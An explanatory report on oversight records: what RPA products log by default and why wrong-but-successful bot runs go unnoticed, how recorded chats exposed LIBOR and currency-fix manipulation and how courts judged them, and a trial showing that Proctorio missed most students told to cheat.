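Customers also need to be told about recording, and the recordings themselves can show that they were not. When the CNIL investigated the insurer AG2R La Mondiale, it listened to the last 50 calls by two subcontractors that recorded 30% of their outgoing calls. It found that they had not told people about the recording or their right to object, according to the law firm Soulier Avocats.

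Bots and computer-use agents have no private messages that a screenshot could expose, so the limits that protect workers mostly don't apply to them. An employer could probably justify recording an agent's whole session where it could not record a worker's. But the customers whose accounts appear on the screen have the same rights in both cases, and a full video of every session would capture far more of their data than a sample would.

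## Deployed systems: screenshots and execution logs of robotic process automation

An employer could record the screen during every run of a software bot without intruding on anyone's private messages, but RPA products are not set up to do this. By default, they keep a text log and, at most, add screenshots when a run fails. A run that finishes with the wrong result leaves much the same record as a correct one.

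### How an unattended bot works through a queue

A developer builds a bot as a series of steps on screen elements, such as clicking "New invoice", typing the supplier's number and the amount into their fields, and pressing "Post". A central controller, which UiPath calls Orchestrator, queues the work items, starts the bot on a machine that nobody is using, and stores the log.

Each item in the queue has a status. On UiPath, an invoice is "new" when it joins the queue and "in progress" once a bot picks it up. The bot's own script then sets the status to "successful" if it reaches the end of its steps or "failed" if it detects a problem. If the script sets neither, the item becomes "abandoned" after about 24 hours. Nobody outside the script confirms a success, so "successful" means only that the bot reached the step that sets that status.

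An exception is an error that interrupts the normal steps. A business exception occurs when a case breaks a rule or lacks data, and a system exception occurs when a program does not respond. UiPath's *Orchestrator user guide*, which calls system exceptions "application exceptions", gives the example of a bot that copies employees' phone numbers into a financial program. If the program freezes, the bot cannot find the field, but a second attempt may work. If a number lacks a digit, the program will reject it every time until someone corrects it. UiPath can therefore retry application exceptions automatically, but by default it doesn't retry business exceptions.

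The phone number with a missing digit raises an exception only because the field rejects it. If someone had swapped two digits instead, the field would have accepted the number and the bot would have marked the item as successful. A bot raises an exception only when a case breaks a rule, and developers write rules only for errors they have thought of. O2's bot presumably raised no exceptions when it sent customers several iPhones.

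### What the products record

The details differ between UiPath, Blue Prism and Microsoft's Power Automate.

| | Text log by default | Pictures after a failure | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath (cloud) | Start and end of each run and item, and errors, but not the values entered | A screenshot every half second for the last 40 seconds | Screenshots: 30 days |
| Blue Prism | Steps of the main process, but not those of the "objects" that operate other programs | One screenshot, if switched on | Only the latest screenshot from each machine |
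| Power Automate | Each action, for runs started from the cloud service | One screenshot, if switched on | Text logs: no automatic deletion in the default format |

At the default settings described in UiPath's *Recording* (updated February 2026) and *Log levels* (updated December 2025), a failed run can leave about 80 screenshots. In Blue Prism, an administrator must first allow screenshots, according to Blue Prism's *System settings*, and the developer must then tick a box on the step that raises the exception. According to Blue Prism's *Exception Stage*, written for an older version, each new screenshot replaces the last one from the same machine. If ten invoices fail on one machine overnight, only the screenshot of the tenth failure remains in the morning.

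Power Automate takes a screenshot when a run fails only if the option is on for that bot, according to Microsoft's *Power Automate console*. Since January 2023, administrators have been able to block these screenshots entirely, because they could expose confidential data to anyone who opened the run's details (Microsoft's *Prevent capturing screenshots when flow runs fail*).

Video is a newer addition to Power Automate. Microsoft planned an April 2026 preview of a feature that saves video of the last 60 seconds before a failure. Captions show which action the bot was carrying out, so a technician can see, for example, that a security prompt was covering the button it had to press. Customers have to turn the feature on in the advanced settings, which are described in Microsoft's *Trigger desktop flows from cloud flows*. At first, the video was available only on the machine that ran the bot.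 Microsoft's *View unattended run video logs in portal* (2026) announced a preview from 15 September that lets staff watch it in a web browser.

UiPath's automatic recording depends on the whole run ending in a faulted state, according to *Media Recording Not Working*, a thread on the company's user forum. Many developers use a standard template that catches exceptions, so that one frozen window does not stop the bot from processing the remaining invoices. The run then ends normally and leaves no screenshots, so developers who handle exceptions could end up with fewer recordings than those who don't. In *Orchestrator Recording (Execution Media)*, a customer with this problem complains of still having to program screenshots separately for each process. UiPath now offers a video setting for runs in which individual items fail, but customers have to switch that on too.

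Some customers log even less than the defaults. Blue Prism's *Logging Best Practice* advises them to cut logging sharply when a bot starts live work, keeping little more than errors, decision points and the step that fetches the next item. It also advises leaving out the data each step handles. It describes reducing logging over time as common practice, for example from 100% in the first week to 50% in the second.

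Blue Prism's advice is reasonable because a bot that runs all day can fill the database, slow down other bots and produce a log too large to archive, and client data in a log is a liability. But a fault with a rare trigger may not appear until the third month, when the log contains much less information to explain it.

Microsoft estimates that each logged action takes up about 3 kilobytes in its newer log format, so a bot that performs 60 actions for each of 1,000 invoices will produce about 176 megabytes of logs. Here too, customers can save storage by keeping logs only for runs that fail, which Microsoft's *Enhanced governance control for desktop flow logs* suggests for those who have limited storage and don't need to audit successful runs. When a run fails, the log includes all of its actions, even those that worked. But if the customer starts a separate run for each invoice, an invoice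 that goes to the wrong account without causing an error will leave no action log.

Text logs may not last long either. UiPath's *Managing robot logs* gives a 30-day limit for execution logs in recent versions of the software. The cloud controller also deletes the job records of newly created processes after 30 days by default. Customers can archive these records instead, but the archive leaves out screenshots and videos, according to UiPath's *Orchestrator in Automation Cloud™*. For customers who run the controller on their own servers, UiPath keeps videos indefinitely unless they choose deletion after seven days.

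### A thousand invoices

Suppose a UiPath bot posts 1,000 suppliers' invoices overnight. Twenty lack an order number, and ten fail because the accounting program freezes on the first attempt and every retry. The bot posts the other 970 and marks them successful. Five of these are from Hartley Ltd, but the bot posted them to the account of Hartley & Sons, which came first in the search results. The amounts are correct and both accounts exist, so the accounting program accepts the entries.

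| Invoices | Status | What reaches a person |
|---|---|---|
| 965 posted correctly | Successful | Nothing |
| 5 posted to the wrong account | Successful | Nothing |
| 20 without an order number | Failed: business exception | The item and the reason |
| 10 stopped by the frozen program | Failed: application exception | The item and the error, perhaps with screenshots |

In the morning, a manager can assign the 30 failed items to a reviewer, who marks each one as verified or sends it back to the bot. UiPath allows this only for items that failed or were abandoned, so the five wrong postings cannot enter the review queue, even if somebody suspects them. The office's report will show a success rate of 97%, although the bot handled 96.5% of the invoices correctly.

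The log of a wrong posting may not help a reviewer much. At its default settings, UiPath's log includes the account number only if the developer added it. With the settings Blue Prism recommends for live work, a reviewer might see that the bot found a matching supplier, but not which one. Power Automate's fuller log could well contain the account number, since Microsoft advises customers to hide sensitive inputs from it. But nothing in the log would distinguish the wrong entry from the 965 correct ones, and the reviewer would still need the original invoice to see the mistake.

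Recording every run on video would not solve the problem. If the bot takes 30 seconds per invoice and handles the whole queue in one run, it works for more than eight hours. UiPath's three-minute video would show only about the last six invoices. The company could start a separate run for each invoice, but someone would then have to watch up to 970 videos of apparently successful work.

A clerk could instead compare a random sample of the successful postings with the original invoices, without watching any video. A sample of 50 has a 23% chance of including at least one of the five mistakes. The clerk would have to check about 440 of the 970 postings to raise that chance to 95%. After finding one mistake, the clerk could find the other four by searching for Hartley Ltd.

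### Whether anyone reads the logs

The software makers' manuals explain how to open a log or a screenshot, but not how often customers do so. Two American inspectors general examined how government agencies used their bots, and the more detailed of their reports describes a review system that was set out in writing but not carried out.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had 119 active bots by December 2022. Its policy required "bot custodians", the employees who run the bots, to review the activity logs every week for logic and processing errors. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the programme's managers told auditors that the custodians had never received access to the logs, so the custodians had not done any of these reviews.

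The policy also called for "baseline monitoring", which would alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to, but the programme never developed it. The programme did not complete the required annual review of each bot either. Staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023 GSA published a revised policy that dropped all three checks.

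The weekly reviews would have taken a lot of work, though perhaps not an unrealistic amount. Reviewing 119 bots every week means about 6,200 reviews a year, which at 15 minutes each would take roughly 1,550 hours, or slightly less than one full-time job. GSA had claimed that its bots saved more than 240,000 hours a year. The inspector general found that figure unreliable because nobody had checked it with the people who used the bots, but even if the bots saved only a tenth of that, the reviews would have taken about 6% of the time saved.

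The reviews might not have found much. If GSA's logs contained as little as UiPath's do by default, a custodian could have read them every week without noticing an invoice in the wrong account. The staff may have been right that the weekly review was a poor control, but that was a reason to replace it with a better one. GSA's senior finance and technology officials accepted the auditors' recommendations but not all of their findings. An undated status page from GSA OIG lists four of the seven recommendations as open, including one to assess whether the monitoring controls are well designed.

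Access to the bots was much looser than access to their logs. GSA's rules allow 14 days to report that someone no longer needs an account. Of the 56 custodians assigned to bots that GSA had retired, 55 kept their access longer than that. Seven of them could still use a bot that handled personal data almost ten months after GSA retired it.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) seems to have had trouble at an earlier step, capturing the logs. HUD began using bots in 2018, according to HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program* (2023). Five years later, HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) still recommended procedures "to capture and monitor centralized logs" so that someone could audit what the bots had done.

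Two agencies are too few to show how common such neglect is. Inspectors general tend to choose programmes they consider risky and to look for shortcomings, so their audits may overstate it. Published case studies of bots probably understate it, since companies rarely invite researchers in to study a failure, and Blue Prism sponsored the O2 study. GSA's auditors warned that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed, but they did not say this had happened. The firmer lesson from GSA is that a written requirement for weekly log reviews is weak evidence that anyone does them.

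### Comparing the result with a second record

Reconciliation means comparing what the bot entered with a record that the bot did not write. For the invoices, the company could export the supplier, invoice number and amount of each of the 970 postings and match them with the suppliers' statements. Software can do the matching and list the differences for a clerk. This checks every posting, and nobody has to open a log or screenshot unless something doesn't match.

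The company will find the mistake only if it compares the accounts one by one. Counting the entries will show 970 successful invoices and 970 postings, and the totals will also agree because the bot entered the right amounts. If each of the five invoices was for £400, Hartley Ltd's account will be £2,000 too low and that of Hartley & Sons £2,000 too high.

The second record also has to be independent of the first. If the bot chooses the wrong supplier number and copies it into both the accounting program and a spreadsheet, the two records will match but both will be wrong. A supplier's statement is better evidence because it comes from outside the company, but it may arrive only once a month, and by then the company may have paid Hartley & Sons. A purchase order is available sooner, so the company could hold each payment until the supplier on the order matches the one on the posting.

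Some correct postings will fail to match, for instance because a supplier prepared its statement before sending the latest invoice. If this happens to 2% of the 965 correct postings, the clerk will get about 19 false alarms along with the five real mistakes. Investigating 24 differences is far less work than checking 440 randomly chosen invoices, and it should find all five mistakes, while the random check would probably find at least one.

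Reconciliation shows that an entry is wrong but not how the error happened. A recording might have shown the bot choosing the first Hartley in the list, but the default settings don't produce one. This is only a modest loss with a scripted bot, because the developer can run the same invoice through a test copy of the accounting program and will probably see the same mistake. A contact-centre worker could not reproduce a misjudged call so exactly.

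Some violations leave both records in agreement. If a fraudster submits a false invoice and has also planted a matching purchase order, the bot will post the invoice correctly and the comparison will show no discrepancy. A bot that posts every invoice to the right account could also copy thousands of suppliers' bank details it doesn't need, and the accounts would still balance. Detecting the copying would require a check on how much data the bot reads and moves, such as the baseline monitoring that GSA required but never built.

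## Case records: what trader recordings showed in the LIBOR and foreign-exchange scandals

Traders often put their reasons in writing, whereas a software bot's log rarely shows why it posted an invoice to the wrong account. In the scandals over an interest rate called LIBOR and the 4 p.m. currency fix, thousands of emails, chats and recorded calls show traders asking for favours, explaining what they stood to gain and thanking each other afterwards. The banks had much of this evidence on their own systems for years before anyone acted on it.

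### How a trader could profit from LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. Contracts worth well over $300 trillion used it, according to Lord Leggatt (2025) in the UK Supreme Court judgment *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*. For US dollars, 16 banks each submitted an estimate for every length of loan shortly after 11 a.m. The firm that did the calculation dropped the four highest and the four lowest and averaged the other eight. EURIBOR, the equivalent for the euro, worked similarly but with more banks.

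At each bank, an employee called a submitter chose the figure. This took judgement because the bank usually had not borrowed that amount for that period at that moment.

In a simple interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays LIBOR, so a trader who is about to receive LIBOR gains if that day's rate is slightly higher. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told the bank's London submitter that his team would prefer a high one-month rate because they were due to receive it on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%. The other seven estimates used in the average were all 4.29%, so the published rate was 4.29063%. On $15 billion for one month, the difference is worth about $7,800, at the expense of the other parties to the contracts.

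The *Final Notice* (2012) on UBS from the Financial Services Authority, which became the FCA in 2013, describes a trader who stood to gain $2 million for each basis point (hundredth of a percentage point) that the six-month yen rate rose. On 29 June 2009 the trader asked for a high figure, and UBS raised its estimate from 0.72% to 0.75%. If the estimate was among the middle eight at both levels, that change alone raised the published rate by three eighths of a basis point, worth $750,000. An estimate too extreme to count could also help by pushing another bank's figure into the middle eight.

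During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason to understate their rates that was unrelated to traders' positions. A high estimate suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to the bank that submitted it, so some banks submitted figures that were too low, a practice the industry called "lowballing".

### What the traders wrote

The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays records at least 257 requests to the bank's submitters between January 2005 and June 2009, covering dollar LIBOR, yen LIBOR and EURIBOR. In March 2006 two traders asked for a low three-month dollar rate on a day when many of their contracts would settle. The submitter answered, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% and 4.91%. One of the traders promised the submitter a place of honour in a future book about the business, but the submitter preferred not to be in any book.

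On a Thursday in December 2006, a trader emailed a request for a low dollar rate the following Monday. A submitter told a colleague to oblige, then set a calendar reminder for 11 a.m. on the Monday. Barclays' estimate fell by half a basis point that Monday and went back up the next day. An investigator with only the submissions would have seen a tiny dip, but the email and calendar entry showed who had wanted it and who had arranged it.

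The FSA also compared 111 requests about dollar LIBOR with the rates Barclays submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. The FSA gives no comparable figure for days without a request, and a submission could match a request for "high" or "low" by chance, so the submitters' replies are better evidence of what they were doing.

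UBS's traders made more than 800 documented requests to their own submitters about yen LIBOR between 2005 and 2010. They made more than 1,000 to brokers, who passed market information to other banks and could influence those banks' estimates. About 40 UBS staff, including 11 managers, took part directly, and at least 70 more belonged to the chat groups and email lists where some of the requests appeared. In June 2009 a submitter invited requests in a chat with 58 participants. A manager privately warned the submitter to be careful, and the submitter agreed that a public chat was the wrong place to invite requests.

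The traders seem to have worried more about people watching the rate than about people reading their chats. In 2009 a UBS trader used an electronic chat to discuss a plan to push down the six-month yen rate with a broker, who warned that a sudden fall would look suspicious. The trader agreed to lower the rate in stages. UBS's estimate then fell by 12 basis points over about a month, mostly in steps of one or two.

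These counts are minimums, because many requests were never written down. Barclays traders discussed their requests openly at their desks, and at least one shouted across the room to check that nobody wanted the opposite. The FSA concluded that every LIBOR estimate UBS made in the currencies and loan lengths it traded was at risk of improper influence.

### What raised suspicion, and what compliance staff checked

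Journalists raised the first public doubts by comparing banks' LIBOR estimates with other evidence of what the banks paid to borrow, a kind of reconciliation that required no access to recordings. In September 2007 Bloomberg asked why Barclays' estimates were so high. In April 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks' estimates looked too low compared with the rates they were paying to borrow elsewhere.

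It worked for lowballing, which could move an estimate by 20 basis points or more, but was much less likely to reveal a favour worth one basis point. Leggatt notes that nobody could tell from a submitted rate whether it suited a trader, because that depended on what the trader held that day. Regulators began to investigate in about 2008. The traders' requests came to light gradually, and investigators probably found some of them while looking for lowballing.

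Barclays' compliance department had three chances to find the problem sooner. In September 2007 a senior manager pointed out that submitters should not know what the traders stood to gain, and another manager emailed Compliance about the bank's obligations. Compliance agreed to draft a policy, then decided it did not need to keep submitters and traders apart. It did not question the manager or the submitters. Two weeks later a trader told a submitter that the desk was hoping for a high rate.

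In December 2007 a submitter complained in an email that Barclays and other banks were contributing "patently false rates". Compliance telephoned the FSA, expressed a vague concern about other banks and said that Barclays' own figures were within a reasonable range, but did not speak to the submitter. In late October 2008 a submitter copied Compliance into an email saying that senior management's latest instruction would break the rules. A compliance officer replied that Barclays should submit its own view of the rate, but did not make sure that this happened.

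By then the officers concerned knew that the CFTC was investigating LIBOR. The FSA's notice does not give the date when an investigator first read the traders' messages. Barclays began formal monitoring of unusual submissions only in April 2010. The FSA fined the bank £59.5 million in June 2012, and American authorities fined it another $360 million, according to the FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings*.

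The FSA had also missed warning signs. Its review found that the clearest signs pointing to a particular firm were two telephone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008. In the April call, a Barclays manager more or less admitted that the bank was understating its rates along with the others. The review concluded that the FSA should have considered the likelihood of lowballing, but that it was preoccupied with the financial crisis and did not regulate how LIBOR was set.

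After the press reports of 2008, UBS looked for manipulation, but in a way that was unlikely to find it. The review covered only dollar LIBOR, the currency in the news, although the great majority of the documented requests concerned yen. UBS asked a submitter to test whether the bank's dollar estimates had moved with its overall trading position over four months. That submitter had been responsible for those estimates, and had also rejected a trader's request during the period and not reported it. The test could easily miss favours for a trader whose position was offset by another trader's. At least three of the managers involved in the review already knew about the manipulation.

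The review led to weekly "exception reports", which compared UBS's estimates with the published rate or the bank's actual borrowing costs. The reports did not detect a single case of manipulation. UBS had set the tolerance at ten basis points, while traders were often asking for changes of one or two. The bank never prepared a report for yen. The four managers UBS had made responsible for the integrity of the process all knew about the manipulation.

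UBS received a regulator's enquiry in June 2009. That autumn the bank took the job of choosing its LIBOR estimates away from its traders. Some of them kept lobbying the new submitters, disguising their requests as general market news. FINMA (2012), the Swiss regulator, found that neither UBS's compliance department nor its internal auditors had uncovered the misconduct. The auditors had examined the relevant business five times without considering how the bank chose its estimates. The FSA fined UBS £160 million in December 2012.

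### Would reading more messages have helped?

A random sample of Barclays' messages would almost certainly have missed the requests. At the bank's later volume of 2.4 billion communications a year, 257 requests over four and a half years would be about one in every 42 million communications.

A reviewer who knew where to look could have found a trader's request to the submitters in an afternoon. In February 2006, Barclays' dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days on which the bank submitted a dollar rate. Reading the submitters' messages for two of the 20 days, chosen at random, would have given a reviewer a 97% chance of seeing at least one request. A small sample would have been enough because traders had to go through a handful of submitters to influence the rate.

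The reviewer would also have needed to recognise the request as a violation. UBS had no policy on LIBOR submissions until August 2008, and Barclays had no specific controls until December 2009. The FSA found that many people at UBS considered the manipulation normal and acceptable. A reviewer from the same business might have read a request for a low rate and taken no action.

### How a trader could profit from the 4 p.m. fix

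The currency fix was based on actual trades instead of estimates. For the major currencies, the data provider WM Reuters calculated its 4 p.m. rate from trading between 30 seconds before the hour and 30 seconds after. Pension funds and asset managers use the rate to value what they own, and many ask a bank to buy or sell currency for them at whatever the fix turns out to be.

Suppose a bank's clients want to sell pounds for dollars at the fix. The bank has to buy those pounds at 4 p.m., so it sells pounds in the market to avoid being left with them. It profits if its average selling price is higher than the fix. Selling heavily just before and during the minute can push the fix down, which increases the bank's profit but gives the clients fewer dollars for their pounds.

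The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) on the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) reconstructs one such afternoon from chats and trading records. Between 3:22 and 3:54 p.m., traders at RBS and three other firms told one another in a chat room how much their clients wanted to buy or sell. To reduce the number of trades that would push the rate the other way, some offset those orders against other firms' orders. RBS had to sell £202 million for its clients, and it increased that amount to £399 million by trading with others in the market.

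In the nine minutes before the window opened, RBS sold £167 million on the main trading platform while the pound fell from $1.6276 to $1.6233. It sold another £182 million during the window, almost a third of the pounds sold for dollars on the platform in that minute. The fix came out at $1.6218. RBS made $615,000, about 0.15 cents on each pound it had to sell, and the traders congratulated one another in the chat.

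A bank honestly managing its clients' orders would also have sold pounds around 4 p.m. and pushed the price down a little, so the chats help to show what the traders intended. But a reviewer might have become suspicious without reading them, since RBS had sold nearly twice as much as its clients' orders required. RBS monitored some currency trades in London but had not designed the checks to find this behaviour.

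A keyword search of the chats would have required some knowledge of the traders' slang. They called the pound–dollar rate "betty", which is rhyming slang, and their orders "ammo". They also used code words for clients, so a search for the clients' names might have found nothing.

### Warnings and monitoring in the currency business

In November 2014 the FCA fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS and UBS a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control their currency traders between January 2008 and October 2013. It found that monitoring at all five banks was not designed to identify the traders' misconduct. The CFTC fined the same banks more than $1.4 billion. In May 2015 the FCA also fined Barclays £284 million.

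RBS began what the FCA calls "very limited monitoring" of chats in January 2010, but failed to notice that traders were disclosing clients' orders or colluding with other firms. In October 2010 and January 2012, clients complained that the bank had disclosed information about their orders. Between those dates, a trader asked whether it was inappropriate to share such information. Any of the complaints, or the trader's question, could have led a reviewer to the right chat room.

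In August 2012 RBS banned its traders from permanent chat rooms with other firms. The number of chat rooms fell substantially, though some traders exploited exceptions to the ban. The bank tested a better monitoring system that winter and introduced it fully only after October 2013.

UBS received whistleblowing reports about its currency traders between November 2010 and December 2012, according to the FCA's notice on UBS. The bank's internal reports in 2011 and 2012 found serious gaps in its controls on market conduct. At both RBS and UBS, some of the people who managed the business knew about the misconduct or took part in it.

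Neither bank could claim that the problem was unknown. The FSA published its Barclays notice, including traders' messages, in June 2012, and the period of currency misconduct ran for another 16 months. The embarrassing publicity evidently did not stop other traders from doing something similar, although the FCA does not say whether they did it less often afterwards.

### Did surveillance catch the misconduct?

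Routine review of messages did not uncover the misconduct in these cases. The FSA describes no review at Barclays or UBS that uncovered the LIBOR requests, and RBS's chat monitoring missed the currency misconduct. People inside and outside the banks raised suspicions for other reasons, and investigators then used the recordings to work out what had happened.

| Case | Period examined starts | First warning described | Outside inquiry | From start to inquiry |
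|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, LIBOR | January 2005 | September 2007: senior manager | By October 2008 | At most 3¾ years |
| UBS, LIBOR | January 2005 | April 2008: press | June 2009 | About 4½ years |
| RBS, currencies | January 2008 | October 2010: client | About October 2013 | About 5¾ years |
| UBS, currencies | January 2008 | November 2010: whistleblower | About October 2013 | About 5¾ years |

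The delays are approximate. Some misconduct may have begun before the regulator's starting date or, in the currency cases, well after it. The date of the currency inquiry comes from the FCA's statement that it took 13 months. Bloomberg had reported in June 2013 that traders were rigging the fix. RBS told the FCA about its traders' behaviour promptly, according to the regulator, but about three years after the first client complained. Somebody at the bank had presumably read the chats by then.

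Once investigators opened the recordings, they could identify the requests, match them to particular days, and show which managers had received them. They could also check what Barclays had told its regulator, the FSA. In a December 2007 phone call that the FSA later quoted, a manager assured a colleague that LIBOR had come up in a meeting with the FSA but that the bank had not admitted posting the wrong rates.

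However, if a British bank had kept its chats for only five years, an inquiry that began in October 2013 could have found no chats from the first nine months of 2008. If the bank had kept its calls for only one year, the current US minimum, almost five years of calls would have been missing.

The regulators' notices are good evidence that surveillance failed at these banks, but they cannot be used to estimate how often surveillance works. Regulators write long notices about misconduct that went on for years. If a bank's reviewers had caught a trader's first request, the bank might have dismissed the trader quietly, and there would have been no scandal to write about. The notices also don't show how many traders followed the rules because they knew about the recordings, or how many broke the rules and were never caught.

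### How the courts read the same messages

The banks settled with the regulators and received discounts on their fines for doing so. Individual traders had more reason to fight, and courts had to decide whether what the traders had written amounted to a crime.

In Britain the Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Seven were found guilty at trial, two pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted. Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, was sentenced in 2015 to 14 years in prison, which an appeal court cut to 11. He served five and a half years, according to the CCRC's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. A separate jury acquitted all six brokers accused of conspiring with him.

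Hayes admitted asking for rates that would help his trading. He argued that on most mornings a bank could honestly submit any figure within a range, and that he had only asked submitters to choose from the end that suited him. The trial judge told the jury that if a submitter had taken any account of commercial advantage, the figure could not, as a matter of law, be genuine or honest. In July 2025 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. Leggatt held that a submission was false if it did not represent the submitter's real opinion, and that the jury should have decided whether it did. He added that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict either man.

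An American appeal court had gone further in January 2022, when it reversed the convictions of Connolly and a colleague, Gavin Black. It did not dispute that the Deutsche Bank submitter had changed the figure to please the traders. But it held that prosecutors had not proved the submission was false, because they had not shown that the bank could not have borrowed at that rate. Leggatt objected that a bank can always find someone to lend to it at more than the market rate, so under the American test an inflated submission could never be false.

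The choice of test matters a lot for the Barclays submitter who posted 4.90% while believing the right figure was 4.91%. In England the message would be strong evidence of a false statement, because it records his real opinion, but in the American court it would prove little unless Barclays was unable to borrow at 4.90%. One of the bank's submitters told the FSA that he had moved figures by a basis point or two for traders, but thought Barclays could still have raised money at those rates.

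Currency traders' chats did not guarantee convictions either. In October 2018 a federal jury in New York acquitted three former London traders, from JPMorgan, Citigroup and Barclays, of conspiring to fix prices, although prosecutors had the messages from the traders' shared chat room. Juries do not give reasons, so we do not know how this one interpreted the chats.

The rules were unclear when the traders wrote the messages. Parliament did not make it a specific offence to give misleading information for setting a benchmark until 2012. The FCA had no detailed rules for this type of currency trading, though industry codes condemned manipulation and required traders to protect clients' information. The Bank of England knew from meetings with chief dealers that firms were using chat rooms to discuss their orders before the fix and offset them against one another. The FCA says that offsetting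 orders is not always improper. A reviewer who found such a chat in 2010 would have had to decide whether it was collusion or ordinary business, with little guidance on how to tell the difference.

A recording can show what a trader wrote, but a reviewer needs a rule to judge it by. In June 2010 Barclays issued a rule that only the people responsible for a LIBOR estimate, and their managers, could discuss it in advance, and that staff had to report any attempt to influence it. This was much easier to apply than a test of honesty, because a reviewer could mark a trader's request as a violation without working out what the submitter believed or whether the rate had moved. But the rule applied only to LIBOR. In April 2011 a trader at another firm asked a Barclays trader for a high EURIBOR estimate, and the Barclays trader responded positively and did not report the request.

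## Trials and audits: automated flagging of recorded exam sessions

Remote exam software is supposed to flag which recordings a reviewer should open, a signal the banks lacked. It is also easier to test than trade surveillance, because researchers can ask volunteers to cheat and count how many get caught. The University of Twente in the Netherlands ran such a trial during the pandemic. Audits and a bar exam in California provide evidence about what institutions do with the flags.

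### From webcam to suspicion score

Remote proctoring (the American word for invigilating) starts with a program on the candidate's own computer. One widely used product, Proctorio, runs as a browser extension. It records the candidate through the webcam and microphone, and monitors the screen, typing, copying and pasting, and attempts to leave the exam page.

Proctorio then calculates a suspicion score from 0 to 100, using weighted measures such as noise, head and eye movements, and a second face in the picture. By default, a score up to 35 is low and one of 60 or more is high. The software separately counts "abnormalities", the ways a candidate differs from the group's average. The teacher can change the weights at any time, even after the exam, and gets a recording with the suspicious moments marked.

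A candidate's result therefore depends partly on the teacher's settings and on the other candidates. If a teacher triples the weight on noise, someone who lives beside a busy road will look more suspicious without having done anything differently.

In a statement quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, the proctoring company Proctorio says that all decisions about exam integrity belong to the exam administrator or institution. ExamSoft's chief executive takes the same position on that company's software (Vos, in *Responding to Senators*). EFF objects that companies cannot advertise how well their tools detect cheating and then blame schools when something goes wrong. The companies' position is reasonable only if somebody at the institution examines the flags.

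### Six volunteers told to cheat

For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues paid 30 computer science students at Twente to sit a test like one they had already taken. They told six to cheat, five to act nervously while answering honestly, and the other 19 to behave as they would in a real exam. The six devised their own methods and could discuss them with one another. Some got answers from other people and some looked them up.

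At its default settings, the software gave none of the 30 students a high score, so it missed all six who cheated. Because it flagged nobody, its lack of false positives is not evidence that it can distinguish honest students from cheaters.

Six members of staff then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer for each student. They did not know who had been told to cheat, but they could see the software's scores, which determined how much they should watch:

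- Above 30: the whole recording
- From 21 to 30: every peak that the software had marked
- 20 or below: a spot check

Some students had to restart the test, so there were 40 recordings, and the rule required reviewers to watch 20 of them in full. The reviewers found this so boring that they struggled to concentrate, and all of them switched to clicking on the highlights. They then relied on the software to point out the right moments, which it had largely failed to do.

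| Cheating student's highest score | Viewing required by the rule | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Whole recording | Caught |
| 37 | Whole recording | Missed |
| 36 | Whole recording | Missed |
| 25 | Marked peaks | Missed |
| 25 | Marked peaks | Missed |
| 13 | Spot check | Missed |

The student the reviewers caught was conspicuous, having been locked out of the exam several times and left six separate recordings. Two honest students had higher scores, 51 and 49. A reviewer wrongly judged the one with 49, who had been told to act nervously, to be cheating. All six students the reviewers labelled as nervous had been told to behave normally.

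The reviewers also said that the webcam showed too little of the desk and that students often moved it too quickly during the compulsory room scan. They said outside noise set off many flags, as did looking down to work out an answer on paper.

Bergmans and colleagues then adjusted the software's weights once they knew who had cheated, which a teacher would not know. They followed Eindhoven University of Technology's recommendation that staff always review the top fifth of scores. The default weights put one of the six cheating students in the top fifth. Two other sets of weights, one emphasising sound and the other typing, added two more, but the reviewers had already cleared both students. The researchers also tried to design a separate set of weights to expose each cheating student, but for three of the six, no combination put the student in the top fifth.

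### How far to trust the trial

The trial had only six students for the software to catch. If the software's true sensitivity were 39%, it would miss all six about one time in 20, and the stricter two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 46%. The reviewers caught one of the six, a success rate with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 64%. The trial is good evidence against the claim that Proctorio reliably caught students like these, but the sample is too small to show whether the software was useless or mediocre at detecting them.

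The volunteers were also unusually skilled. An ordinary student might have left more traces, though perhaps not many more. Bergmans and colleagues had asked for technical methods because an informal test had already shown that Proctorio could barely detect simpler ones. They do think Proctorio would easily expose some crude cheating, such as two candidates working together side by side, but none of the six tried this.

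The students' marks did not count, so those who cheated may have looked calmer than they would have in a real exam. Twente's computer science students overwhelmingly opposed online proctoring. The volunteers knew that the trial would inform the university's decision about it, so some may have wanted it to fail.

The researchers extend their conclusion to remote proctoring in general because they consider Proctorio representative of the best products. One product is too little evidence for that. Proctorio is a browser extension with limited access to the rest of the computer, and other software may detect more.

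Proctorio responded by referring the news site Motherboard to three other studies. None was a controlled experiment or tried to find out whether the software catches people who cheat, according to the Motherboard article quoted by Downes, who writes a newsletter on educational technology. About four years after the trial, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) still found little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating. Comparisons of scores from proctored and unproctored exams, such as those discussed in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), cannot provide this evidence, because a lower score on a proctored exam may reflect deterrence or anxiety and does not identify who cheated.

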